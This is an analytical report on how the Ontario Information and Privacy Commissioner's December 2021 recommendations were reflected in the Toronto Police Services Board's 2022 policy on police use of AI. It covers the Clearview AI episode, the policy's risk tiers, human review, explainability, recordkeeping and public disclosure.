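# The Ontario privacy commissioner's recommendations on the Toronto police AI policy

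## How the policy and the commissioner's advice came about

On 28 February 2022 the Toronto Police Services Board adopted a policy, *Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2022), on how the city's police may acquire and use artificial intelligence (AI). The police must rate every new AI tool for risk before they use it. They may not use the riskiest tools, and they need the Board's consent for tools in the next two risk levels. Ten weeks before the vote, Patricia Kosseim, the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, had sent the Board 15 recommendations on a draft. The adopted policy contains only some of what she asked for.

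The Board acted because neither Ontario nor Canada had a law that fully governed AI, and the province had issued no comprehensive guidelines for its use in policing. On its public consultation page, *Use of New Artificial Intelligence Technology Policy*, the Board described the policy as, to its knowledge, the first of its kind from a Canadian police board. Other Ontario forces, including London's, have since followed, as Global News reported in *London police latest Ontario force to introduce artificial intelligence framework*.

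### The Board, the Service and the IPC

The Toronto Police Service (the Service) operates under a Chief of Police. The Toronto Police Services Board (the Board), a civilian body of elected politicians and appointees, oversees it. Shelley Carroll, a city councillor who has served on the Board, says an Ontario police board, like a city council, handles policy, budget and accountability and leaves operations to the staff.

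Section 41(1)(a) of Ontario's Police Services Act, the statute in force at the time, required the Chief to run the Service in accordance with the objectives, priorities and policies that the Board established. The AI policy (the Policy) therefore consists largely of instructions about what the Chief "will" or "will not" do. One of them is to write the procedure, the Service's own detailed rules for carrying out the Policy. The Policy contains no penalties. Officers answer for their use of AI through the Service's existing professional standards process, and the Chief answers to the Board. In *Trying to police the way cops use AI-based investigation tools*, the journalist John Lorinc thought this division of labour elegant on paper but warned against assuming that the Chief would enforce the new rules.

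The third institution is the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario (IPC), which oversees the Municipal Freedom of Information and Protection of Privacy Act (MFIPPA). The Act covers municipal bodies, including police. In her letter to the Board of 20 December 2021, *The Toronto Police Services Board's Public Consultation*, Kosseim lists her office's duties under the Act as investigating complaints, resolving appeals, reviewing privacy practices, conducting research, and offering guidance and comment on municipal initiatives. In this letter she was commenting on an initiative. She did not decide a complaint or order anything, and the Board was free to accept or reject any of her advice.

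### Clearview AI

Two years before that letter, Toronto officers had begun using a face recognition tool without the knowledge of their Chief or the IPC. The tool came from Clearview AI, an American company. Four Canadian privacy commissioners later explained how it worked in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation of Clearview AI, Inc* (2021). The software copied images of faces from public websites, including social media, and stored them with links to their sources. It then converted each face into a set of 512 numbers. When a user uploaded a photograph, the software converted that face in the same way, compared the result with the whole database of more than three billion images, and returned the matching images with their source links.

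A Toronto detective who worked on child exploitation cases saw American agencies demonstrate Clearview AI at a meeting in the Netherlands in October 2019. Her section got a free trial soon after she returned. The Toronto Police Service reconstructed what happened next in an internal review, *Clearview AI* (March 2020). Intelligence officers were using the software within days. In December the detective presented it to about 100 colleagues at a case conference, and registrations rose sharply. The Service never bought a licence or signed an agreement with the company. Chief Mark Saunders learned of the tool on 5 February 2020, a few weeks after *The New York Times* had brought it to public attention, and ordered officers to stop using it that day.

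The Service at first denied that its officers had used Clearview, as Timm and Syed noted in *Toronto police admit to using Clearview AI's facial recognition tool* (2020). On 13 February it told reporters that some members had been "informally testing" the product since October, according to Global News' *Toronto police service confirms some members tested Clearview AI's controversial facial recognition tool* (2020).

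Officers had used Clearview more than the phrase "informal testing" suggested. The internal review, which CBC News obtained through an access to information request, counted 115 officers who had run 2,827 searches in under four months. By the Service's count, 64 of them had only tried the software out or trained on it. The other 51 had used it in 84 criminal investigations, and the reviewers judged that it had advanced 25 of them. They also found that nine officers had kept using Clearview after the order of 5 February, apparently unaware of it. On 6 March the Chief's office prohibited any AI that the Board and the Service had not already approved.

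The Service already had a face recognition system, which it bought from NEC in 2018 after a privacy impact assessment (a study, made before a system is used, of what personal information it handles and the resulting risks). That system compared suspects only with the Service's own arrest photographs, and six trained people had access to it. Clearview's product was far more intrusive, and many more officers got access to it without such an assessment because it came as a free trial rather than a purchase.

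In *Statement on Toronto Police Service Use of Clearview AI Technology*, Brian Beamish, Ontario's commissioner at the time, wrote that his office had known nothing of the matter until the Service contacted it on 5 February 2020. He questioned whether any use of Clearview could be acceptable. The federal commissioner and those of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta, but not Ontario, issued the formal findings in February 2021. They concluded that Clearview had collected people's images without the consent the law required, that its purposes would have been inappropriate even with consent, and that its practice amounted to mass surveillance. Clearview, which had left the Canadian market in July 2020, rejected the findings.

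Those findings concern a company's duties under private-sector privacy law, so they do not settle whether Toronto's officers broke any rule. A separate investigation by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada is closer to the Board's problem. It examined the national police force, the RCMP, which had also used Clearview, and found "serious and systemic gaps" in how the force tracked and assessed new ways of collecting personal information.

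Lorinc, writing in March 2022, called the Policy "the direct result of public outrage" over Clearview. The Board gave the absence of legislation as its reason for acting and did not name Clearview in the draft or the Policy. Its example of extreme risk, however, was face recognition software with illegally sourced data that could result in mass surveillance, which is close to what the four commissioners had found Clearview to be. Kosseim, who worried that officers might think the rules did not cover free trials, cited a *BuzzFeed News* report on police use of Clearview. Clearview also sent the Board a submission. This evidence makes Lorinc's account plausible but does not prove it.

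### From first comments to approval

IPC staff commented on an early version of the policy in June 2021. The Board's staff also consulted the Ontario Human Rights Commission, the Law Commission of Ontario (a law reform body), the Canadian Civil Liberties Association and several academics, and worked with the Service's Chief Information Officer on the method for rating risk. Later that year the Board released a revised version, also titled *Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology* (the draft), for public comment.

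The Board received more than 40 submissions, most of them from individuals. Others came from the telecommunications company TELUS, the Law Union of Ontario and the Toronto Police Accountability Coalition. The Public Interest Advocacy Centre (PIAC) reviewed the draft provision by provision and concluded that it would not keep new tools from introducing or perpetuating bias. The Toronto Police Service (2021) itself made a submission through its Equity, Inclusion & Human Rights Unit. The longest list of recommendations came from a group of legal experts supported by LEAF, a charity that litigates for gender equality, and the Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto research group that studies digital surveillance. In *Submission to the Toronto Police Services Board's Use of New Artificial Intelligence Technologies Policy*, Thomasen, Dunn and Robertson (2021) made 33 recommendations and urged the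 Board not to treat police use of AI as inevitable.

Kosseim's letter followed on 20 December. She accepted the Board's basic design, with stricter safeguards for riskier uses, as "a reasonable conceptual foundation" and compared it to the AI Act that the European Union was then considering. She made 15 recommendations, in four groups. In six, she asked for a clearer scope and a better way of rating risk, and in four, for more openness and oversight. Two concern explainability (how far people can understand why a system produced a given result) and human review of a system's output. In the last three, she asked the Board and the Service to keep consulting, including with the IPC and the public.

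The Board approved the Policy at its meeting of 28 February 2022. Its staff presented the final text with a report that described some of the changes since the draft and discussed some of the recommendations they had left out. The Board amended the Policy on 11 January 2024.

### Who must approve what

The approval process starts with a risk assessment by the Service itself. The Service must do this before it seeks money for a new AI tool, acquires one (even for free), signs an agreement to use or share one, or uses an existing tool for a new purpose. The assessment places the tool in one of five risk tiers, which determine how much say the Board has. The examples below are the ones the Board gave the public in 2021. At least one is out of date, since a tool that suggests where to send officers now counts as high risk.

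| Risk tier | The Board's example from 2021 | What the Chief must do before using a new tool |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme | Face recognition with illegally sourced data that could result in mass surveillance | Nothing suffices; the Chief may not acquire or use the tool |
| High | Analytics that recommend where to deploy units to suppress crime | Report to the Board and obtain its approval |
| Moderate | Traffic analysis that recommends where to deploy officers | Report to the Board and obtain its approval |
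| Low | Software that transcribes the audio of body-worn cameras | Notify the Board and explain the rating |
| Minimal | A translation engine for the Service's website | Neither notify the Board nor seek approval |

For a high-risk or moderate-risk tool, the Chief's report must cover 16 subjects, including the need for the tool, the source of its training data, the vendor's record on security and ethics, the results of any privacy impact assessment, feedback from the IPC and others, and a plan to reduce the risks. The Board can then commission an independent review, ask for more analysis, allow a pilot, or approve the tool with conditions. It considers these reports in public, except for legally confidential material.

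For a low-risk tool, the Chief only has to inform the Board of a decision already taken, "at the earliest possible opportunity". The Service rates the tools itself, so if it rates a moderate-risk tool as low-risk, the Board never votes on it. The Policy's one outside check is that members of the public can send concerns about a tool to the Board's Executive Director, who must alert the Board if the rating looks too low.

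### Comparing the texts

Comparing the draft, the December 2021 letter and the Policy shows what became of Kosseim's advice. A recommendation counts as adopted if the Policy contains all of it, partly adopted if the Policy contains some of it, and not adopted if the Policy contains none of it. These labels describe wording and do not establish that the Board changed a passage because the IPC had asked.

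Several people or groups often asked for the same change. Kosseim wanted the Service to assess the AI it was already using, as did Thomasen and colleagues and the Ontario Human Rights Commission, in its *Consultation on the Toronto Police Services Board's Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies*. Kosseim wrote that she agreed with the Law Commission of Ontario about publishing the assessments of AI tools, a point it had made to the Board in September 2021. Other changes have no visible connection to her letter. For example, Thomasen and colleagues complained that the draft did not treat a lack of independent validation as a sign of high risk. The Policy does so for some tools, though Kosseim had not raised the issue.

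The advisers also disagreed about systems that are not fully explainable. The Human Rights Commission wanted the Board to class any such system as an extreme risk, and so to ban it. Kosseim thought a system's opacity should make its other risks weigh more heavily, but did not by itself make the risk extreme. The Board could not have followed both recommendations, and where it did not follow Kosseim's advice, it may have preferred another adviser's.

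A comparison that starts from the draft can also understate the IPC's influence, because it misses any IPC advice the Board had already accepted. The IPC's staff had commented on an earlier version in June 2021, and the Board said that the draft reflected the input it had gathered before the public consultation.

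## What counts as AI and how its risk is rated

Seven of Kosseim's 15 recommendations concern the first two steps of the approval process, which are deciding whether a tool counts as AI and placing it in a risk tier. Tools outside the definition need no assessment, and the Board never votes on tools in the two lowest tiers.

The Policy text that the Toronto Police Services Board now posts includes the January 2024 amendments. Lorinc described several of its most important passages in March 2022, including a wider definition of mass surveillance and a ban on software that predicts who will offend, so these date from the first vote. Other wording could date from 2022 or 2024. On its consultation page, the Board said the final text included "several improvements to the risk categories" and better definitions, but it gave no reasons for particular changes.

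### The definition of AI

The Toronto Police Services Board's draft set two conditions for a product to count as "AI technology". The product had to collect or use information about members of the public or their actions. It also had to use "automated analytical problem-solving models" to help or replace police staff in sorting, ranking or making other decisions about that information or those people. The Board's examples included machine learning, neural networks and computer vision. The definition also covered any product that required a privacy impact assessment before use.

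In her letter, *The Toronto Police Services Board's Public Consultation* (2021), Kosseim called this definition "unnecessarily complicated". It mixed a description of the technology with rules about which tools the Board wanted to govern, and its last clause could cover products that contain no AI. For instance, an ordinary records database may need a privacy impact assessment simply because it stores names and addresses. She recommended a short, clear definition in plain language (Recommendation 1).

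The Board did not adopt it. Both conditions remain in the Policy almost word for word, and the list of examples is longer. The clause about privacy impact assessments is gone, probably because of the 2024 amendment. According to the Toronto Police Services Board's *Police Board to hold Hybrid Public meeting on January 11, 2024*, staff recommended using only the "core definition" from then on to save resources.

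On a literal reading, the mixture that Kosseim objected to excludes the Board's own example of minimal-risk AI, a translation engine for the Service's website. Such a program uses no information about members of the public and doesn't help anyone make decisions about them, so it would not count as AI technology or belong in any tier.

Kosseim also wanted to know who counted as "members of the public". It was unclear whether the phrase included crime victims, suspects, people in custody, job applicants and the officers themselves. She wrote that without an answer, it was uncertain whether the rules covered software that cracks phone passcodes, streamlines recruitment or monitors officers' stress. The Policy still does not define the phrase. But it refers to "members of the public and Service Members", which suggests that the two are separate groups and that a tool using only data about officers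 falls outside the rules.

### The definition of bias

The draft defined biased output as output that was consistently flawed because of the technology's design or training data, and that misidentified certain types of subjects or assigned them characteristics that disadvantaged them on illegitimate grounds.

Kosseim thought the second half of this definition would make it harder to apply. A person who sees a skewed result may be unable to trace its cause. Training data can also be accurate and still reflect an unfair situation. Suppose police stop people in one neighbourhood far more often than elsewhere. The records of those stops may contain no errors, yet software trained on them could rate the residents as more suspicious. It is unclear whether such data would count as "flawed". In recommendation 2, she therefore asked the Board to define bias by its outcome alone and supplied wording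 for the change.

The Board instead added more causes to its definition of bias. The Policy defines bias as "systematically flawed output that is affected directly or indirectly by flaws" in the design, the training data or the system's autonomous learning. The definition now covers objects and locations as well as people, which matters for software that maps crime. The words "or indirectly" make a cause easier to establish, but someone must still establish one, so recommendation 2 counts as not adopted.

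The loss may be small when rating tools, because an assessor who cannot prove bias can still put a tool in the extreme tier for harm due to "other flaws", or in the high tier for poor data. The definition matters more for the Policy's fairness principle, which applies to every use of AI and forbids increasing or perpetuating "bias in policing".

### Free trials and tools already in use

Kosseim worried about free trials like Clearview's because the draft had no section on scope. Readers had to infer its coverage from the definition of AI and a five-part definition of "new AI technology". A tool was new if the Service had never used it, had added AI to an existing product, wanted to use a tool for a new purpose or with substantially different data, or linked existing data to create a new dataset for an AI tool. Recommendation 3 was to add a scope section with criteria and examples, and to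 extend the Policy explicitly to individual officers' use of AI, including free trials.

The Policy has no such section and does not mention trials, but two of its rules apply to them. Officers may not use new AI without approval and training, and the Service must assess a new tool before acquiring it, even if it is free. Had these rules existed in October 2019, the detective who brought Clearview back from the Netherlands would not have been allowed to try it on her own initiative. Recommendation 3 is therefore partly adopted, but the Board can take little credit for responding to it because both rules were already in the draft. The Board did add the training requirement. It also extended the duty to assess AI from tools used "in the field" to those used in the Service's "operations", which makes it harder to argue that office software is exempt.

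The draft was weaker on tools the Service already had. It required the Chief to stop using any extreme-risk tool as soon as someone identified it, and to report high-risk and moderate-risk tools to the Board, both by December 2024. But it did not expressly require anyone to look for these tools. Kosseim pointed out that a technology has a risk level only if somebody has assessed it. Her Recommendation 5 was to require that assessment, and in her reasons she asked that the Chief first screen existing products for AI components.

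The Board adopted this recommendation. Under the Policy, the Chief must "initiate immediately" a process to identify and analyse all AI in use, complete it by December 2024 and report the findings. The Policy also imposes two duties that go beyond what Kosseim asked for. If an existing tool is found to be high-risk or moderate-risk, the Chief must present a plan to pause its use within three months, evaluate possible harms and seek the Board's approval to continue. If the tool is extreme-risk, the Chief must stop using it and assess the harm it may have done, including any effect on criminal proceedings.

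The Toronto Police Service completed its search in time for the Board's January 2024 meeting, and the results appear on its *artificial intelligence* page. According to a letter from the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, the report to that meeting described five systems in use, one of them rated high-risk.

### What puts a tool in a tier

The Board defined the tiers, in the draft and again in the Policy, by listing features that put a tool in each of them.

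| Tier | Draft | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme | No human in the loop; covert mass surveillance; slowing an operator's reactions where lives are at risk; likely harm or effects on rights despite safeguards; data from illegal or unknown sources | The same, but with a "qualified" human and a wider definition of mass surveillance. Added: predicting that a person or group will offend; using data from street checks |
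| High | Data of poor, biased or unknown quality; training data open to malicious influence; biometrics linked to personal information; behaviour that is not fully explainable | The same. Added: helping to identify people for arrest, detention or questioning; suggesting how to allocate police resources; lack of independent validation in a tool otherwise rated moderate |
| Moderate | A human reviewer who may have trouble spotting bias or other failures; suggesting how to allocate resources | The same difficulty for the reviewer. Added: training data based on the Service's existing data. Moved to high: allocation of resources |
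| Low | Any other tool that helps officers make decisions about members of the public | The same, but for "administrative" decisions |
| Minimal | All remaining AI | All remaining AI |

Kosseim objected that the risk tiers had examples but no definitions, and that the examples were of different kinds. Mass surveillance is a harm, poor data is a defect, a missing reviewer is a gap in oversight, and face recognition is an application. She argued that this would make it hard for an assessor to compare two products meant for the same job, or to judge which of two safeguards reduces a risk more.

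In the first part of recommendation 6, the commissioner proposed that risk ratings start from kinds of harm: mistreatment, discrimination, loss of autonomy, intrusion into private life, psychological harm, and loss of trust in the police and the courts. The Service would rate each by severity and likelihood, and use examples only to illustrate the levels. In the other two parts, she asked that assessments consider the context of use, including the combined effect of several systems, and that members of affected communities help develop the ratings.

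The Board took up the first part by describing the Policy's tiers as "based on their potential to cause harm", but the lists still follow as before, with no scale of severity or likelihood. Since the lists are only a minimum, the Chief could still add such a scale to the procedure, which must include a detailed risk assessment tool.

In its 2021 examples, the Toronto Police Services Board included two systems that recommend where to send officers, rating the one for crime high risk and the one for traffic moderate. The draft rated any tool that suggested how to allocate resources as moderate risk, unless another feature pushed it higher. The Board resolved the inconsistency by rating all such tools high. This makes it harder to underrate software that directs patrols to supposed crime hot spots, but it also raises the rating of the traffic system, whose likely harms are smaller. Kosseim's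 method could have rated the two systems differently, while the Board's list treats them alike. The Board votes on both moderate-risk and high-risk tools, but high-risk tools get two years of initial monitoring instead of one and a review every two years instead of every five.

Most of the other changes are also stricter. The ban on predicting who will offend covers groups as well as individuals. The ban on street-check data covers information officers collect by stopping people and recording their details, a practice known in Toronto as carding. Training AI on other police data is rated a moderate risk, which some critics consider too low. Kate Robertson, a lawyer who co-wrote the submission by Thomasen and colleagues, told Lorinc that reusing police data to train AI was "very high-risk".

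The Policy may have accidentally loosened the draft's rules by adding the word "administrative". The draft rated a tool as low-risk if it met none of the higher criteria but helped officers make decisions about members of the public, so the Board would be told about it. The Policy refers only to "administrative decisions". Read literally, this would put a tool that helps detectives make investigative decisions in the minimal tier, unless it had a feature of a higher tier, and the Chief would not have to tell the Board about it. The Board is unlikely to have intended this.

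The Policy adds little to the draft on the second part of recommendation 6. Using a tool for a new purpose, or linking datasets for it, triggers a new assessment of that tool, but no rule requires the Service to consider the combined effects of several tools. The Policy goes further on the third part. The draft required the Chief to consult "experts and stakeholders" on the procedure, including the tiers, while the Policy names whom to consult, including affected communities, the IPC, the Ministry of the Attorney General, the Anti-Racism Directorate and independent experts. Overall, the Policy partly adopts recommendation 6.

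### An openly announced camera system

The draft's extreme tier covered mass surveillance, which the Board defined as "indiscriminate covert monitoring" of a population or a significant part of it. Kosseim objected to the word "covert". She agreed that the police should not conduct covert mass surveillance, but wrote that overt mass surveillance "also poses major risks" and that the draft left its status unclear.

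In a hypothetical case, the Service wants to install cameras across much of Toronto, with software that follows people from one camera to the next and alerts officers to unusual movements. It announces the plan, publishes a map and puts a sign under every camera. An officer checks each alert before anyone acts on it, and the data come from lawful sources.

The draft counts the system as AI because it collects information about members of the public and helps officers decide whom to look at. The system is not covert, so it does not meet the definition of mass surveillance, and it meets none of the other criteria for extreme risk unless it is likely to cause harm despite safeguards. It is high-risk if the software links faces to names or if nobody can fully explain its alerts. Otherwise it may be only moderate or low risk. The draft does not forbid it in any of these three tiers, and the Board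 could approve it in the high and moderate tiers.

Surveillance no longer has to be covert to count as mass surveillance under the Policy. The term covers monitoring a population, or "a significant component" of it, and analysing data gathered indiscriminately about that many people. A camera system that monitors a significant component of Toronto's population is therefore an extreme risk, even if signs and a map disclose the cameras, and the Chief is not allowed to adopt it whatever the safeguards.

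The result now depends on the meaning of "significant", which the Board did not define. A network covering half the city would surely qualify, but one covering a few blocks might not. Because there is no rule on combined effects, if the Service proposed ten small networks, one district at a time, each could pass as too small to count, even though together they would monitor the same people as the large one.

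### Human review

In both texts, the human in the loop is someone who can compare a system's input with its output and must confirm the output before anyone acts on it. A tool with no such person counts as an extreme risk.

Kosseim thought the mere presence of a human reviewer guaranteed little. Reviewers may defer to a system because it seems more objective than their own judgement, a tendency known as automation bias. If a system has learned from biased policing, a reviewer needs the training to recognise that bias, and enough time and information to act on it. She also objected that the draft's risk tiers treated the absence of human review as a harm in itself. She saw review as a safeguard that the Service should require or recommend depending on a tool's other risks.

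Recommendation 11 had four parts. The first was a process for choosing which decisions to automate, based on how much discretion they involve, how well the system performs and the consequences of a mistake. Kosseim suggested that some decisions might require so much discretion that AI should not make even the initial recommendation. The other parts were to give reviewers the time, resources, information and capacity to do the job, to keep logs of their reviews and interventions, and to include measures of human oversight in the reports to the Board.

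The Board added that the human must be "qualified", a term it did not define, and "accountable for any decision made" on the tool's recommendation. The Policy also requires training before use, which partly provides the capacity that Kosseim had in mind. The Chief's plan for reducing a tool's risks must provide for audits of its use, but the Policy has no rules on reviewers' time, logs of their interventions or measures of their performance. It also has no general process for deciding what to automate, although it does ban predicting offences. The Board adopted only a small part of Recommendation 11.

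Human review also remains a criterion for the tiers. A tool with no reviewer is an extreme risk and therefore forbidden. If the Service assigns a qualified reviewer who "may have difficulty identifying bias or other decision failures", the same tool can drop two tiers, to moderate, provided it has no other high-risk feature. This supports Kosseim's objection, because a reviewer who cannot spot the failures may offer little more protection than no reviewer.

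### Explainability

Kosseim wrote that the draft put any AI that was not fully explainable in the extreme tier, but the draft that the Toronto Police Services Board published puts such systems in the high tier. Her argument that a system's opacity alone should not decide its tier applies in either case.

The commissioner accepted that there was no settled standard for a good explanation. What people need to know depends on who is asking, why, and what could go wrong without an answer. For face recognition, draft guidance from Canada's privacy authorities called for tests of how often a system makes false matches and misses true ones, but did not require a full account of how it identified a particular person. In Recommendation 12, the commissioner advised treating explainability as reducing risk and its absence as increasing it, and setting a minimum level of explainability for every tier.

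The Board kept the criterion in the high tier and added a definition. A system is explainable when its users can understand its results, why it reached them, and how different input would have changed them. This test is demanding, especially because the tier requires a system to be "fully" explainable. Speech-to-text programs generally run on neural networks, and their users can seldom tell why the software produced one word rather than another. Taken literally, the criterion makes transcribing body-worn camera audio a high-risk use, although the Board had given it as the example of low risk. An assessor must either overrate a fairly harmless tool or quietly ignore the criterion. Under Kosseim's approach, a tool that could do little harm would not be rated much higher for being hard to explain.

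The Policy does not set a minimum level for all tiers, so it does not adopt recommendation 12. Kosseim wanted the minimum partly because of low-risk tools. When a person asks the police what information they hold about her, or challenges a decision as unfair, the Service cannot answer properly unless someone there understands what its software did.

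## Privacy, public disclosure and oversight

Most of Kosseim's other eight recommendations deal with what people outside the Service can find out about its AI and who has a say before officers use it. The exception is Recommendation 4, which concerns the Policy's scope and so affects all the others.

### Information that identifies nobody

Privacy law mostly protects personal information, meaning information about an identifiable individual. Kosseim argued that AI can harm the interests that privacy protects even without using personal information. Analysts can study a small sample of people and apply what they learn to a whole community, and the police can then make decisions about that community. Those decisions can limit residents' freedom even if no file contains their names.

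One of Kosseim's examples was gunshot detection, which uses microphones in a neighbourhood to alert the police when software classifies a noise as a shot. The system need not record who fired or be used to make decisions about identifiable people. But its alerts draw officers to the areas with microphones, and the police may then change their patrol routes or raise an area's risk level. Officers are likely to find more crime in neighbourhoods they watch more closely. They may also concentrate on offences visible on the street and neglect others, such as cyberattacks and white-collar crime. Kosseim saw the same danger in giving AI systems crime statistics from which identifying details had been removed.

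The draft aimed to preserve the privacy, rights and dignity of "individuals and communities", but its definition of AI did not make clear whether the rules covered de-identified information or the use of information about one group to make decisions about another. In recommendation 4, Kosseim asked the Board to include de-identified and group information explicitly.

The Board did not adopt the sentence Kosseim wanted. The definition in the Policy still refers to "information about members of the public or their actions", as it did in the draft. These words probably cover a gunshot detector anyway. The definition mentions personal information as one kind of information about the public, which implies that there are others. Firing a gun is an action, so a recording of the shot is information about an action even if nobody knows who fired. The definition also requires that the software help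 staff categorize information or make decisions about it, and telling gunshots from fireworks is categorizing. Kosseim's sentence would have ruled out one argument a vendor could still make, that its sensors measure sound at a location and a location isn't a member of the public. That argument is weak, since the product exists to detect what people do.

The definition is harder to apply when a program uses information about one group to make decisions about another. For example, a program might learn from arrests in one district how burglary varies with the type of housing, then rank the streets of a second district by risk. The definition covers decisions about the information "or the members of the public to which it pertains". On a narrow reading, it excludes the ranking, because the arrest data concern people in the first district and the ranking affects people in the second. On a broader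 reading, it covers the program, because the program also uses facts about the second district, which are indirectly facts about its residents.

A tool that does fall within the definition gets some scrutiny for harm to groups. For example, a gunshot detector that suggests where to send officers is high-risk, so the Chief would have to report to the Board on any disproportionate impact on groups that Ontario's Human Rights Code protects. The Policy's privacy principle is narrower. It protects "the individuals whose information it collects", so it does little for a neighbourhood that the police watch more closely without knowing anyone's name.

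### Keeping records

People have a right under MFIPPA to access their personal information, but they cannot exercise that right if the Service has not kept the information. Kosseim pointed out that the draft had no specific recordkeeping rules for AI, apart from what the Chief's reports and the public list of tools had to contain. In Recommendation 9, she called for the Policy to require such rules, both for retaining personal information and for documenting the Service's use of AI. The Policy has counterparts to some of the eight kinds of record she listed, but only for new high-risk and moderate-risk tools, on which the Chief must report to the Board.

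| Record the IPC wanted | Closest requirement in the Policy |
|---|---|
| Design documentation | A description of how the tool operates, and of documents used to evaluate it |
| How the developer trained the system, and on what data | The source of the training data |
| Information used as input | What the tool will collect, where the Service will store it and for how long |
| Explanations of particular predictions or decisions | None |
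| What human reviewers saw and did | None |
| Incidents of bias or unreliable performance | Audits that monitor errors; notice of significant malfunctions |
| Results of technical or security tests | Evidence of validity, accuracy and security |
| System and security event logs | None, though audits may require them |

The Board added several of these requirements after the draft, including the source of the training data, retention periods, evidence of security, audits and notice of malfunctions. Most of them call for information about a tool before the Service starts using it. The most clearly missing records are those of what happened in a particular case.

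For example, a gunshot detector might classify fireworks as a gunshot, and the officers who respond might search a man walking nearby. To challenge the search, he would want the recording, the software's classification of it, and whatever the dispatcher saw before sending a car. He could learn from the Chief's report how long the Service planned to keep the recording, but the Policy sets no minimum period. Nor does it expressly require the Service to log the classification or what the dispatcher saw. Deleting recordings quickly would protect the privacy of everyone else the microphones picked up, but it could also destroy the evidence he needs.

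Under a principle that is not in the draft, when a decision made with AI may lead to charges, the police must disclose the AI's possible influence to the Crown, which prosecutes the case. That would be hard to do without some record of how they used the tool. The disclosure helps a person who is charged, but not one whom officers search and release.

The audit rule may also lead to better records, because auditors need some record of how officers used a tool. The Chief's plan for reducing a tool's risks must ensure audits of whether officers use it lawfully and for the purposes the Board approved. The Policy does not specify who should do the audits. Kosseim did not ask for audits in recommendation 9, but another submission to the Board, *Use of New Artificial Intelligence Technologies Policy* (2021), listed internal and external audits among its five issues.

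The same plan must provide for notifying the IPC "and/or any other applicable legal authority" of significant privacy breaches, and of malfunctions that may harm people or affect criminal proceedings. This could give the IPC information it lacked during the Clearview trial, but "and/or" means a plan could satisfy the Policy by naming a different authority. The Policy partly adopts Recommendation 9 but omits most of the duty to document.

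### What the public can read

The draft already provided for a public list of the Service's AI. An entry for a high-risk or moderate-risk tool would give its name and maker, its purpose, how the Service uses it, what information it collects, and who could be expected to use it or in what circumstances. Kosseim called the list vital but wanted it to include more information. She wrote that even the developers of an AI system often struggle to explain how it reached a decision, and that the public also needs to know whether the training data was collected unlawfully or through biased practices.

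In recommendation 10, she suggested two models for a fuller list: the Law Commission of Ontario's report *Regulating AI* and the British government's Algorithmic Transparency Standard, which sets out what an agency should disclose about an algorithmic tool. She also asked for publication of algorithmic impact assessments, which study the harms an automated system may cause, including harms to privacy. Only material that MFIPPA exempts from disclosure would stay confidential. At a minimum, she wanted summaries that gave the risk rating, the nature of the risks and the planned safeguards. Canada's federal government had already committed to publishing the results of such assessments, and had done so for software that recognised travellers' proof of vaccination.

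The Policy does not directly require assessments to be published, but three of its sections together have much the same effect for new high-risk and moderate-risk tools. If the Service proposed a gunshot detector and rated it high-risk, section 7 would require the Chief's report to cover the rating and the reasons for it, the results of any privacy impact or other assessment, and the plan to reduce the risks. Section 15 would have the Board consider the report at a regular public meeting, and section 17 would then require the Service to post it online in the tool's entry on the list.

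The draft already required the Chief's report to include assessment results and the Board to review new tools in public "to the greatest degree possible". The firm rule on public meetings and the duty to post reports were added later. The duty to post also covers reports the Chief makes after the Service has begun using a tool. The first is due within 15 months of full deployment, and high-risk tools need another within 27 months. These reports describe the tool's performance and the concerns the public and officers have raised.

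A resident would therefore get everything in Kosseim's minimum summary, but not necessarily the assessment itself. The Chief must describe the "results", which could mean a page drawn from a much longer study. The Board may also withhold information that is confidential under "applicable law", a broader exception than the MFIPPA exemptions Kosseim had in mind. But it can move only that information into a confidential attachment, so it can't withhold a whole report because one passage is confidential.

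The public may learn less about AI tools the Service was using before the Policy than about new ones. Reports on new tools must cover the 16 subjects in section 7. For an existing tool rated high or moderate risk, section 19 requires only the reason for the rating and the plan to pause and evaluate the tool. The Service must post that report too, but it need not include the results of any assessment already done. The Chief's report on the search for AI already in use need only summarize the findings.

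For a low-risk tool, the list gives only the name, the maker and a brief description (the Policy's example is "speech-to-text"). The Toronto Police Services Board had said on its consultation page that the public would also learn why the Service considered such a tool low-risk. The Chief must give the Board that explanation, but section 17 does not require it on the list. It is also unclear whether the explanation must come up at a public meeting, because section 15 covers "reports" and the Chief only has to "inform" the Board about low-risk tools. Section 8 adds a duty to tell the public about many new tools, including low-risk ones, before deployment, but the effort need only match the risk. Minimal-risk tools do not appear on the list.

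This weakens the one outside check on the Service's ratings, because members of the public need to know enough about a tool to challenge its rating. If the Service wrongly rated a gunshot detector as low-risk, its entry might read "acoustic sensor", with no mention of where the microphones were or how the alerts affected patrols. The Service must publish its risk assessment tool, so residents could see which questions an assessor had to answer, but the Policy would give them no right to see the answers. Recommendation 10 is partly adopted, and the Policy's omissions matter most for tools whose risk the Service has underestimated.

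The Board also moved up the deadline for the Chief to post the list, from December 2024 in the draft to "immediately" in the Policy. Since the Chief had until December 2024 to finish identifying the AI already in use, an immediate list could include only the tools the Service knew about. According to the Toronto Police Service, the list became public with the Board's meeting of 11 January 2024.

### Reports from staff and the work of assessors

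Officers and civilian staff are better placed than the public to notice an unapproved tool. In Recommendation 7, Kosseim called for giving them a secure and anonymous way to report violations of the Policy to the Board. She wanted the Board to have a source of information outside the formal reporting structure, in which nearly everything it learns about the Service's AI comes from the Chief. She had already recommended to the Ontario government that staff be able to report violations without fear of reprisal. That recommendation drew on a 2020 resolution on accountability for AI, which her office had co-sponsored at the Global Privacy Assembly, an international body of privacy regulators.

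The Board did not adopt this recommendation. Lorinc noted the omission in March 2022, and the 2024 amendments did not address it. The complaint route through the Executive Director is for "members of the public". An officer could perhaps use it as a private citizen, but the Policy promises neither anonymity nor protection from reprisal. The Policy mentions staff concerns only in its rules for reports after deployment, which require the Chief to describe the concerns he has seen and how he has dealt with them. An officer who thinks the Chief has ignored the Policy would therefore rely on the Chief to report that concern.

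With such a channel, any colleague who heard the detective's presentation could have told the Board about Clearview two months before the Chief learned of it. The Board had no AI policy then, so officers may have seen nothing to report. Now that they must learn to recognise new AI and wait for approval, a colleague would have a clear violation to report. But Teresa Scassa, a privacy law expert at the University of Ottawa, told Lorinc that whistleblower protection laws elsewhere in Canada had not been especially effective.

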